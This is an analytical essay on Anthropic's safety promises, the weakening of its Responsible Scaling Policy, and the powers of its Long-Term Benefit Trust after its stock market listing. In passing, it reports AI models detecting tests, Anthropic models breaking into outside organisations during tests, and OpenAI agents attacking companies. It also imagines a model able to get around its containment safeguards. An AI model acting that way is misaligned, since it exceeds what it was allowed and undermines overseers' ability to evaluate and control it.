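Making a reporting procedure public lets outsiders spot its flaws, as happened with Anthropic's in 2024. An employee explained that staff could anonymously report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy through an outside platform. The reports went to McCandlish, or to the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The employee trusted both McCandlish and Daniela Amodei. But when readers pointed out that someone with a complaint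 about Dario Amodei might not want to take it to his sister, the employee agreed to suggest adding another director.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic after four months and publicly explained why. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. His post on X drew more than 100 million views.

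Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios interview, that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left two months too early to keep his. Giving it up so soon before Anthropic's stock market listing was a real sacrifice, but he lost only shares he had not yet earned, as anyone who leaves a job early does. He kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI. Under the exit papers that OpenAI used before May 2024, he could have lost that as well for calling the company irresponsible.

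Critics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising for powerful products. The timing of Coxon's departure made that suspicion of him harder to sustain, because he could reply that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. This supports his sincerity, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

His claims about Anthropic's conduct were also more modest than his post suggested. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify going faster. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from his account, because it describes a mood and makes a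 prediction but identifies no decision they could check.

SB 53 would probably not have helped Coxon much. He trained models and did not manage their risks, and a post on X is not a report to an official. He could speak without its protection because he mostly gave opinions and described things that were already public, such as the fact that models can detect tests. A colleague who wanted to publish internal test results would face a much greater legal risk.

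Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was still working there when he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

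## Anthropic's safety promises and how far they can be trusted

Jacob Coxon feared that Anthropic would cut corners once pressure from competitors grew strong enough. Anthropic's promise to stop work on any model it could not make safe was supposed to prevent this, but the company withdrew it in February 2026. Critics say Anthropic had already broken an earlier promise not to speed up the AI race.

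Critics and staff often misunderstand each other in these disputes because they mean different things by "promise". A binding commitment is one that someone else can enforce, as a court enforces a contract. A stated intention is a plan that a company announces and may change, though people who relied on it can fairly expect to be told. An impression is what a listener took away from a private conversation, which the two people may remember differently. People rely on all three when they choose jobs and make investments, so a company can mislead them badly without breaking a contract.

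### Whether Amodei promised to stay behind the frontier

Anthropic's founders argued that some safety research works only on very large models, so a safety company has to build them. They also argued that it should avoid making its competitors hurry. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research before offering it to the public. The same month, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build far bigger models than anyone else.

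These public statements of intention were fairly loose, but some people heard a firmer version in private. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic and believed it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reports that another early investor, the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, had the same impression. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the understanding that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and let somebody else go first.

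In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and its later models have routinely done the same. Anthropic announced no change of policy. Ray Arnold, who works on LessWrong, mentioned Moskovitz's belief to several Anthropic employees at a party. Some of them said the company had never made an explicit commitment, and thought Moskovitz might have heard a description of what it was generally trying to do at the time.

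Nobody has published a recording or a written promise, and memories of private conversations are poor evidence of exact wording. Samin at first quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in early 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not at the very front. The quote turned out to be Arnold's recollection of what the employee had said, and Samin removed it. Someone else recalled an employee saying that Anthropic would stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied it.

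Still, Moskovitz and Gwern remember similar assurances, and neither had an obvious reason to make one up. The most likely explanation is that Amodei described his plan at the time and his listeners took it for a promise. Arnold thought that even an innocent misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising large sums to build a dangerous technology and one of the people he misled was a major backer. Another commenter thinks the world is better off because Anthropic advanced the frontier, but wrote that its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

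Anthropic also benefited from the misunderstanding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who said that talk of not pushing the frontier had helped recruit people worried about safety. On this evidence, Anthropic broke no binding commitment, but it let investors and recruits keep believing something that was no longer true.

### The written promise to pause

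Anthropic put its other disputed promise in writing, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of if-then rules. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against the model's misuse and theft. Anthropic called these packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

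Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

The policy always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception applied only in an extreme emergency, but by late 2024 it applied when an ordinary competitor had weaker safeguards.

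| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause or delay | Whenever it could not meet the safeguards that a model required | The same | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors can show that their own models are safe |
| Main exception | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
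| What it owes the public if it goes ahead | Nothing specific to competitors | An admission of the overall risk, and a serious effort to get the US government to regulate | A published report on the risks and on why it went ahead |

The change of October 2024 deserved more attention than it got. A promise to stop except in an emergency is much stronger than one that lets a company carry on because a competitor is careless. Yet the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not list the wider exception among the most notable changes in the 2024 version, which it describes as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

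No version of the policy was strictly binding. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose real power is disputed. Anthropic deals with its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. The main penalty for breaking the policy was therefore embarrassment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies, has said he was counting on embarrassment and never needed the promises to be ironclad.

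### What replaced it

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. Stronger measures, including protecting its models from theft by well-resourced attackers, now appear mainly as recommendations for every frontier developer, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

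Anthropic would still delay development or release in the two situations in the table. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. One situation also requires "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model, and the other requires "strong evidence" that everyone who will has made it safe. Anthropic may be unable to get this evidence because companies keep unreleased models secret, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. The promise will therefore seldom force Anthropic to delay.

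In return, Anthropic took on new publishing duties. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and grade its own progress against them. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk.

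Anthropic has since made small additions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, an April update clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. By July the policy said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. It would be very hard to tell whether the company had broken this stated intention.

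### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, one of the leaders whose promise he was defending, but his arguments can be examined separately from that relationship.

He thinks the old policy worked when it set a target that was hard but possible. To make Claude refuse dangerous requests about weapons even when users tried to trick it, engineers had to build filters into the product, customers had to put up with false alarms, and partner companies had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities but cooperated because of a written requirement. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

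The higher levels looked harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years they would have models whose safeguards would need to withstand attacks by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way for the company to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the highest standard of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

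A requirement nobody can meet also tempts staff to cheat on the measurement and conclude that a model is not quite dangerous yet, because they know that a finding of danger would stop the company. The evidence on biological risk left plenty of room for doubt. Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, the company has a more powerful model.

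Karnofsky also doubts that Anthropic would do much good by pausing alone. Governments had shown little interest in slowing AI down, and he expected that Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors took its investors and recruits. He suggested that a proposal for everyone to stop is more persuasive from a company in the lead than from one that is behind. He says he can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described them in a private document, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them years ahead.

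A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that this misunderstands the purpose of a commitment. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate, even though retaliation would do no good once the missiles had landed. Similarly, a promise to pause might have changed how competitors behaved if they had believed Anthropic would keep it whatever the consequences. The objection is serious because a company that reconsiders its promise when keeping it becomes difficult gives others reason to ignore its next one. But it holds only if competitors would have slowed down in response, and Karnofsky thinks some would have treated Anthropic's pause as an opportunity.

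Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and came round to it. They describe three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which in its own view would have cost it the ability to do useful safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was untrue.
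- It could have dropped the promise and explained why.

They prefer the last option, and given the choice as they describe it, they are right. But Anthropic could have dropped the promise and still offered more in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have put Anthropic far behind any other company. They also worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

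They also raise a harder problem for Anthropic. If it can't act safely alone, it should be one of the most vocal supporters of laws that bind everyone, but in early 2026 it did less than its own argument required. Amodei has since done more, signing the employees' letter in July and publishing a proposal for pacing AI in September.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise in advance was better than quietly breaking it when the time came to keep it. But he objects to what happened in the years before, when people in the AI safety community treated the RSP as a compromise under which Anthropic could go on building powerful models because it had agreed to stop if they became too dangerous. He thinks they relied on a promise, Anthropic gained from their reliance, and it should now face consequences for breaking the promise even if breaking it was correct.

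When a critic complained that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, who has led its alignment stress-testing team, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. Oliver Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

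Hubinger has since said he was explaining where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. Thomas thinks this comment is a bad example for the critics to use, but accepts their general point. He told one critic that the policy's early text, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments". He called this poor judgement, his own included, and said it deserved criticism.

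Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes his explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explains why Anthropic changed its mind, but it doesn't support his claim that there was no U-turn.

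Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, though it did so openly and before the promise came due. Its published text used the word "commit", its staff repeated the word to sceptics, and the company then withdrew what it had committed to. Karnofsky can fairly say that the policy allowed for amendments and that he had never presented it as a guarantee. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, but that it should never have published the policy and should be held to account for publishing it.

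thezvi draws a practical conclusion about language. He wants Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things and to stop saying that it is "committed" to them. The new policy makes this difficult, because it still contains a whole appendix of commitments.

### Samin's accusation and Ngo's objection

Three months before the new policy appeared, Samin argued on LessWrong that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. His argument goes roughly as follows:

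1. Anthropic attracted money and staff by saying that it would put safety ahead of winning the race.
2. Whenever a promise became expensive, its leaders weakened or dropped it, often without saying so.
3. Each case has an innocent explanation, but the changes all moved Anthropic closer to behaving like OpenAI. This pattern is more likely if its leaders mainly want to win.
4. The company's formal structure may be too weak to stop them.
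5. Staff and recruits should therefore not rely on what the leaders say. Those who work on making the models more capable should demand stronger governance or consider leaving.

For the second step, Samin cited the frontier promise, several edits to the RSP, the severance agreements that forbade criticism, and Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes. Samin says Anthropic got most of what it asked for but never formally supported the bill, and he accused the company of trying to kill it. An Anthropic employee called that accusation false and said the company had wanted a weaker bill with a better chance of becoming law.

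Samin has a stronger case on another bill, New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that large fines for minor violations were a "real risk to smaller companies". But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model. Samin called the warning a lie. It was misleading, but Samin did not show that Clark knew this when he wrote it.

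Richard Ngo, the safety researcher who had defended Yudkowsky's worldview, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that it was useful to collect them, but he objected to the conclusion that it was "untrustworthy". He argued that the word tells readers almost nothing without a comparison, because it could mean worse than other AI companies, worse than companies in general, or worse than some ideal. A good critic names a standard, measures conduct against it, and allows that leaders may have honestly changed their minds.

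He picked out Samin's claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Samin might have meant that the two companies give products a similar share of their staff, computing power or executives' time, or only that both sell products. Readers couldn't tell which, or whether Samin had evidence for it.

Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He mentioned this because he was also criticising Samin's earlier attack on a biotechnology company with links to OpenAI. The shares give him no obvious motive to defend Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but anyone with so much money in an AI company might prefer critics of such companies to be gentler. Readers can judge his argument without trusting him, so the disclosure matters less than it would for a claim about private facts.

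Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be true of a complicated organisation. He asked Ngo to name any unfair passage and offered to correct it. Ngo first answered that the whole essay was "optimized to attack", which gave Samin nothing to correct. Samin also rewrote Ngo's comment with himself as the target, to show that Ngo had broken his own rule by attacking somebody's reliability without naming a standard, and had speculated about his Russian background. Ngo accepted that he had been less careful than he wanted Samin to be, but said that a prominent essay with a damning title should meet a higher standard than a comment that began with "I feel confused".

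Samin and Ngo both improved the argument. Most of Ngo's criticism does not undermine Samin's facts, which are more informative when measured against a standard. A modest standard would be that a company weakening a safety promise should announce the change before it takes effect, state exactly what it has dropped, and give its reasons.

| Change | How Anthropic disclosed it | Did it meet the standard? |
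|---|---|---|
| Releasing models that advance the frontier, from March 2024 | It announced no change | No, if this was a promise |
| Dropping the plan to keep its finances ready for a pause, October 2024 | The change log does not mention it | No |
| Dropping the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, October 2024 | It acknowledged the change in March 2025, with a reason | Partly |
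| Excluding more kinds of insider from its protections against theft, May 2025 | It announced the change with a reason, about a week before releasing the first model that needed the protections | Yes, with little notice |
| Dropping the promise to pause, February 2026 | It published a long explanation before any model had forced the question | Yes |

Anthropic has kept weakening its promises, though it has become more open about doing so. Calling the company "untrustworthy" overlooks that improvement, while Anthropic's description of its policy as steadily maturing obscures the fact that the promises have become weaker. Competitors can be judged by the same standard, and Samin himself wrote that the other AI companies behaved much worse over SB 1047.

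### How far a broken promise should lower trust

One commenter on Samin's essay said it makes little sense to trust or distrust a company as if it were one person, because thousands of people influence what it does. He suggested asking whether its leaders' statements help others predict their actions. In the arithmetic below, a trustworthy organisation is one that usually keeps its safety promises when they become expensive.

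Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The new odds that the organisation is trustworthy are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the new evidence if it is trustworthy, divided by the probability of that evidence if it isn't. A recruit might start at 4 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 80%. She then learns of a broken promise, and thinks an untrustworthy organisation is three times as likely as a trustworthy one to have broken it. The odds become 4 to 3, or 57%. A second, independent breach of the same kind makes them 4 to 9, or 31%.

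Two broken promises are stronger evidence that an organisation is untrustworthy if the breaches are independent. Suppose a trustworthy organisation has a 20% chance of breaking any given promise and an untrustworthy one has a 60% chance. If the breaches are independent, the chances of two are 4% and 36%, a ratio of nine. But both may follow from a single decision, such as a conclusion that Anthropic has to keep up with its competitors whatever happens, and then the first breach makes a second more likely. If the chance of a second breach after the first is 60% for a trustworthy organisation and 90% for an untrustworthy one, the chances of both are 12% and 54%, a ratio of 4.5. Starting odds of 4 to 1 that Anthropic is trustworthy would then fall only to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

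Anthropic seems to have broken the frontier promise and the promise to pause for the same reason. Keeping either would have meant holding back while others went ahead. The second breach is therefore weaker evidence than the first about its leaders' general honesty, but probably stronger evidence about whether they would keep a third promise of the same kind, because it helps show what makes such promises fail. It is reasonable to expect Anthropic to publish its Risk Reports on time, but to doubt that it would let a competitor overtake it for the sake of safety.

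All these numbers are invented, and a factor of three may be too high for the February 2026 change. An honest company might well withdraw a bad promise and publicly explain why, so the February change is weaker evidence about whether the leaders are good or bad than a silent edit is.

### What Anthropic has given up for safety

Evidence can also raise trust if it shows that the organisation made a sacrifice an untrustworthy one would have refused to make. Anthropic kept the first Claude off the market in 2022. In 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that its model needed them. thezvi, otherwise a harsh critic, credits it with standing by its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War.

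In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier training, in which models learn by trial and error. It held back this work without a published rule that plainly required it, as the July version of the policy said it might. If a trustworthy organisation were twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to do this, the recruit's odds that Anthropic is trustworthy would rise from 8:9 to 16:9, or 64%. If she had treated the two breaches as independent, the odds would rise from 4:9 to 8:9, or 47%.

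A factor of two may be too high. Anthropic had admitted in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, so even a company that cared only about its reputation had reason to stop. The pause was also partial, and OpenAI had paused training that summer after its own agents attacked outside companies, so Anthropic was not pausing while its main competitor carried on. The pauses show that Anthropic will stop particular work after something has gone wrong, but not whether it would stop before an accident, when its competitors had not, and for long enough to fall behind them.

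thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at important cost to itself. A few weeks without some kinds of training probably falls short of that.

How much trust is enough depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is, and much of the argument about Anthropic's character comes from disagreement about that risk. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% may reasonably forgive some broken promises because they prefer a fairly careful company at the frontier to a careless one. Someone who puts it at 50% will see the same compromises as helping to build something that should not exist yet.

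### Reasons to leave, written down in advance

An employee who waits to see how she feels will probably stay. Each change at the company comes with a plausible explanation from colleagues she likes, and her unvested shares give her a reason to believe it. One Anthropic employee who defended the company against Samin said that he keeps a written list of things that would make him resign. A list like this works better if it names events that somebody else could check, and if the writer gives a copy to a friend outside the company who will ask about it. It could start with these questions:

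- Has Anthropic released a model, or carried on training one, after its own Risk Report found the danger unacceptable? If so, would "our competitors are doing it too" be enough for me to stay?
- Has it weakened a safety promise without telling the public first? How many times would I accept this?
- Has it lowered a goal in its Roadmap because it was going to miss it?
- Has more than six months passed without a Risk Report, or has an outside reviewer said that the public version hides something important?
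- Did it have a clear lead and still not delay, although its policy said that it would?
- Has it privately lobbied against a rule that it supports in public?
- Has anybody lost a job, a promotion or access to information after raising a concern about safety?
- What did the company's leaders tell me when they hired me that I can't find in any published document, and will they put it in writing?
- If I had no shares in Anthropic and a good offer from somewhere else, would I still take this job today?

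## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no money in the company would choose a majority of its board. The trust can replace most of the directors, whereas an employee who thinks the company has broken a safety promise can complain or resign. Since 2024 critics have doubted that the trustees could use their power against the wishes of Anthropic's owners or managers. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 settled some of those doubts and strengthened others.

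### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than shareholders' interests, but directors elected by shareholders have a reason to favour them. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have reasons to balance profit and public benefit properly when a decision would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic".

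The trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove certain directors. The share of the board it elects was to grow in stages and reach a majority by 2027. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, but it does not manage the company. It can choose directors who might dismiss the chief executive, but NDTV Profit points out that it cannot do so itself.

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide published on LessWrong. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee, Anthropic said that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". In practice, that consultation could range from a formality to a veto. Short terms also make it easy for the other trustees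 to drop a colleague who causes trouble.

Neil Buddy Shah, who has led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The original trustees in 2023 had closer ties to the AI safety community. They included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government job, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

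The change has advantages. Bernanke is unlikely to need a job or a grant from anyone in AI safety, and he has long experience with officials who tell a committee only part of the truth. But he would need expert help to judge whether Anthropic had tested a model properly for deception.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock:

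| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors, now four of seven | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The same general matters, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
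| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public shareholders could not outvote them even if they all voted together. The founders wanted this protection because they had divided their stake evenly, leaving each with a modest share of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders of Meta and Snap also have extra votes, but Anthropic's founders have less control over their board than Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta's because their votes elect only three directors.

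Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela hold two of those three seats. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' special vote starts to expire once two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but he thinks that will be well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be strongest after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

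Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Controlled companies may skip some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses this exemption for one committee, which handles board nominations and corporate governance, and KSL reports that it does so to seat Daniela Amodei there. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that most directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

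Anthropic created the trust to make its board more independent, yet the trust's power is now the legal basis for the narrow exemption that lets the company's president, who also chairs the board, help pick board candidates. The trustees can still elect whomever they like to their four seats.

### The argument that the trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the trust is a 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so the public had only a few general descriptions of the trust. According to those descriptions, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but the size of that majority was not given. Stockholders who had held a big enough stake for long enough could also "enforce" the agreement, though the post's author did not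 know what this meant.

Stockholders might never need to use such powers. If trustees know that stockholders can abolish the trust, they may avoid any decision that would provoke stockholders to do so. Outsiders would then see no conflict, and the trust would seem to be working well.

Anthropic's defence is that somebody has to be able to correct the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the law professor John Morley and colleagues, calls the stockholders' power "a kind of failsafe" and says that Anthropic regarded the trust as a modest experiment. The required majority was to rise over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. This is a good reason to have an override, since the public did not elect the trustees, and giving five people permanent, unchecked power over an AI company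 would also be alarming. But it does not answer the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic could have published the required majority, which matters because a 60% threshold would protect the trustees far less than a 95% one.

Critics also complained that the trust was slow to use the power it had. By October 2026 it had elected only three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Another director, Jay Kreps, had stepped down in May, and loops reported more than four months later that one of the trust's seats was still empty. The company's certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the trust's directors had opposed the other three that summer.

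loops also found that nothing in this certificate let other stockholders overrule the trust. Turning the trust's stock into ordinary stock required its own consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Swiss magazine Bilanz, in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), was still calling the trust opaque.

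A prospectus is better evidence than a company's web page, because investors can sue over false statements in it. The 2026 filing establishes the trust's right to a majority of the board. It also removes much of the worry about outside investors, because business partners hold stock with almost no votes and the founders can outvote all Class A shareholders.

But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2024 critics feared that investors would use this power to stop the trustees from putting safety before profit. If he is right, the power now lies with the people who run Anthropic, acting with their employees, and the trustees are most likely to need to restrain those who run the company.

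The employees' votes offer some protection, because the founders cannot use the override alone. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore have less to gain personally from a high share price. They may also be the founders' longest-serving and most loyal colleagues, since early employees had the most shares to pledge.

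### If the trustees stopped trusting the chief executive

Suppose a researcher tells a trustee that the chief executive has hidden test results from the board. The results show that a new model can get around the safeguards meant to contain it, and the company plans to release it in two months.

The trustees would first have to find out whether this was true. They could read Anthropic's published Risk Reports, but management writes those. Anthropic says the trust must receive notice of some actions that could significantly change the company, but a hidden test result is not such an action. The trustees' best option would be to work through the directors they elected. Delaware law lets a director inspect a company's records for purposes related to the job, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that could ask for the results. A determined director might get them within days.

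If the researcher used the company's anonymous channel instead, the report might not reach a director until the next quarterly update under SB 53, and the model could be on sale by then.

If the trustees became convinced, they would need the board to act, because their stock carries no vote on the company's other business. If all seven seats were full and a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors could do so against the votes of the chief executive, his sister and the third director elected with the founders' votes, but only if all four agreed. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of being persuaded, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 41%.

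The trustees could improve those odds by replacing a director who refused. The formal steps might take only a day, but the trustees would need someone able to join the board of a trillion-dollar company in the middle of a crisis, and they had left their last empty seat unfilled for months. If they removed the director before finding a successor, the board would be split three to three. Under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive could then have broken the tie, perhaps even in a vote on his own dismissal. Anthropic may have changed that rule when it went public.

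At best, the trustees might act in three or four weeks, if they had good documents and a replacement director ready. They would need nine months if the report took three months to reach the board, the inquiry took two months, and the search for a director took four.

Everyone else could respond as soon as the news came out:

- **Founders** could keep the dismissed chief executive on the board, because their votes control his seat. He and his sister would need two more founders to direct the Class F vote. If the board had dismissed him for "cause", he might lose his own vote in Founder LLC, and lawyers could argue about that for months.
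- **Employees** could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's staff could also join the founders in overruling the trust, if thezvi has read the prospectus correctly. Many would have money at stake. For up to 180 days after the listing, most existing holders could not sell most of their shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).
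- **Investors** could sell their shares or sue, but they could not outvote the founders or the trust.
- **Suppliers and partners** could press for a quick settlement. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and owes about $70 billion of that within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a bad quarter, but not years of lost customers.

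If Anthropic's board dismissed its chief executive, the trustees would have an advantage that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Staff and investors could put intense pressure on the directors who had voted for the dismissal, but only the trustees could remove those directors. If a director resigned under pressure, the trustees could appoint a replacement who agreed with them.

That advantage would last only as long as the trust kept its powers, so the trustees would need to show evidence to persuade either four founders or enough employees not to overrule them. Before the dismissal, they would have to decide what they could reveal without exposing the researcher or publishing instructions for getting around a safeguard. Saying "We have lost confidence in him" would probably not persuade people, as a similar phrase failed at OpenAI. But if several founders were already worried, the trustees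 could win quickly, and might persuade the chief executive to delay the model without dismissing anyone.

### Whether a court could enforce the purpose

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations gives the trustees limited help in getting a court to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. Directors owe members of the public no legal duty on the basis of their interest in that purpose. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might sue over the harm, but only stockholders can sue the directors for giving the purpose too little weight.

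The listing has made such lawsuits easier to bring. Stockholders need 2% of a private company's shares to sue, but in a listed company they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares. A few wealthy people who care about AI safety could now jointly afford enough shares to sue.

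Winning would be much harder for stockholders, because a director's balancing decision satisfies the law if it is informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board that knew about a danger but released the model anyway, because it thought competitors would do worse, would probably meet this standard. Stockholders would have a better case if the board had never received the test results, because its decision would then not have been informed.

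Judges also have little experience with companies like Anthropic. Morley and colleagues described the trust as an experiment in 2023. After the prospectus appeared, Frazier (2026) used the same word for the company's whole system of governance in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, a podcast with the law scholar Roberto Tallarita. OpenAI's mission has stronger outside protection because state attorneys general supervise its foundation, whereas no official has the same duty to supervise Anthropic's mission.

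### Ways to strengthen the trust

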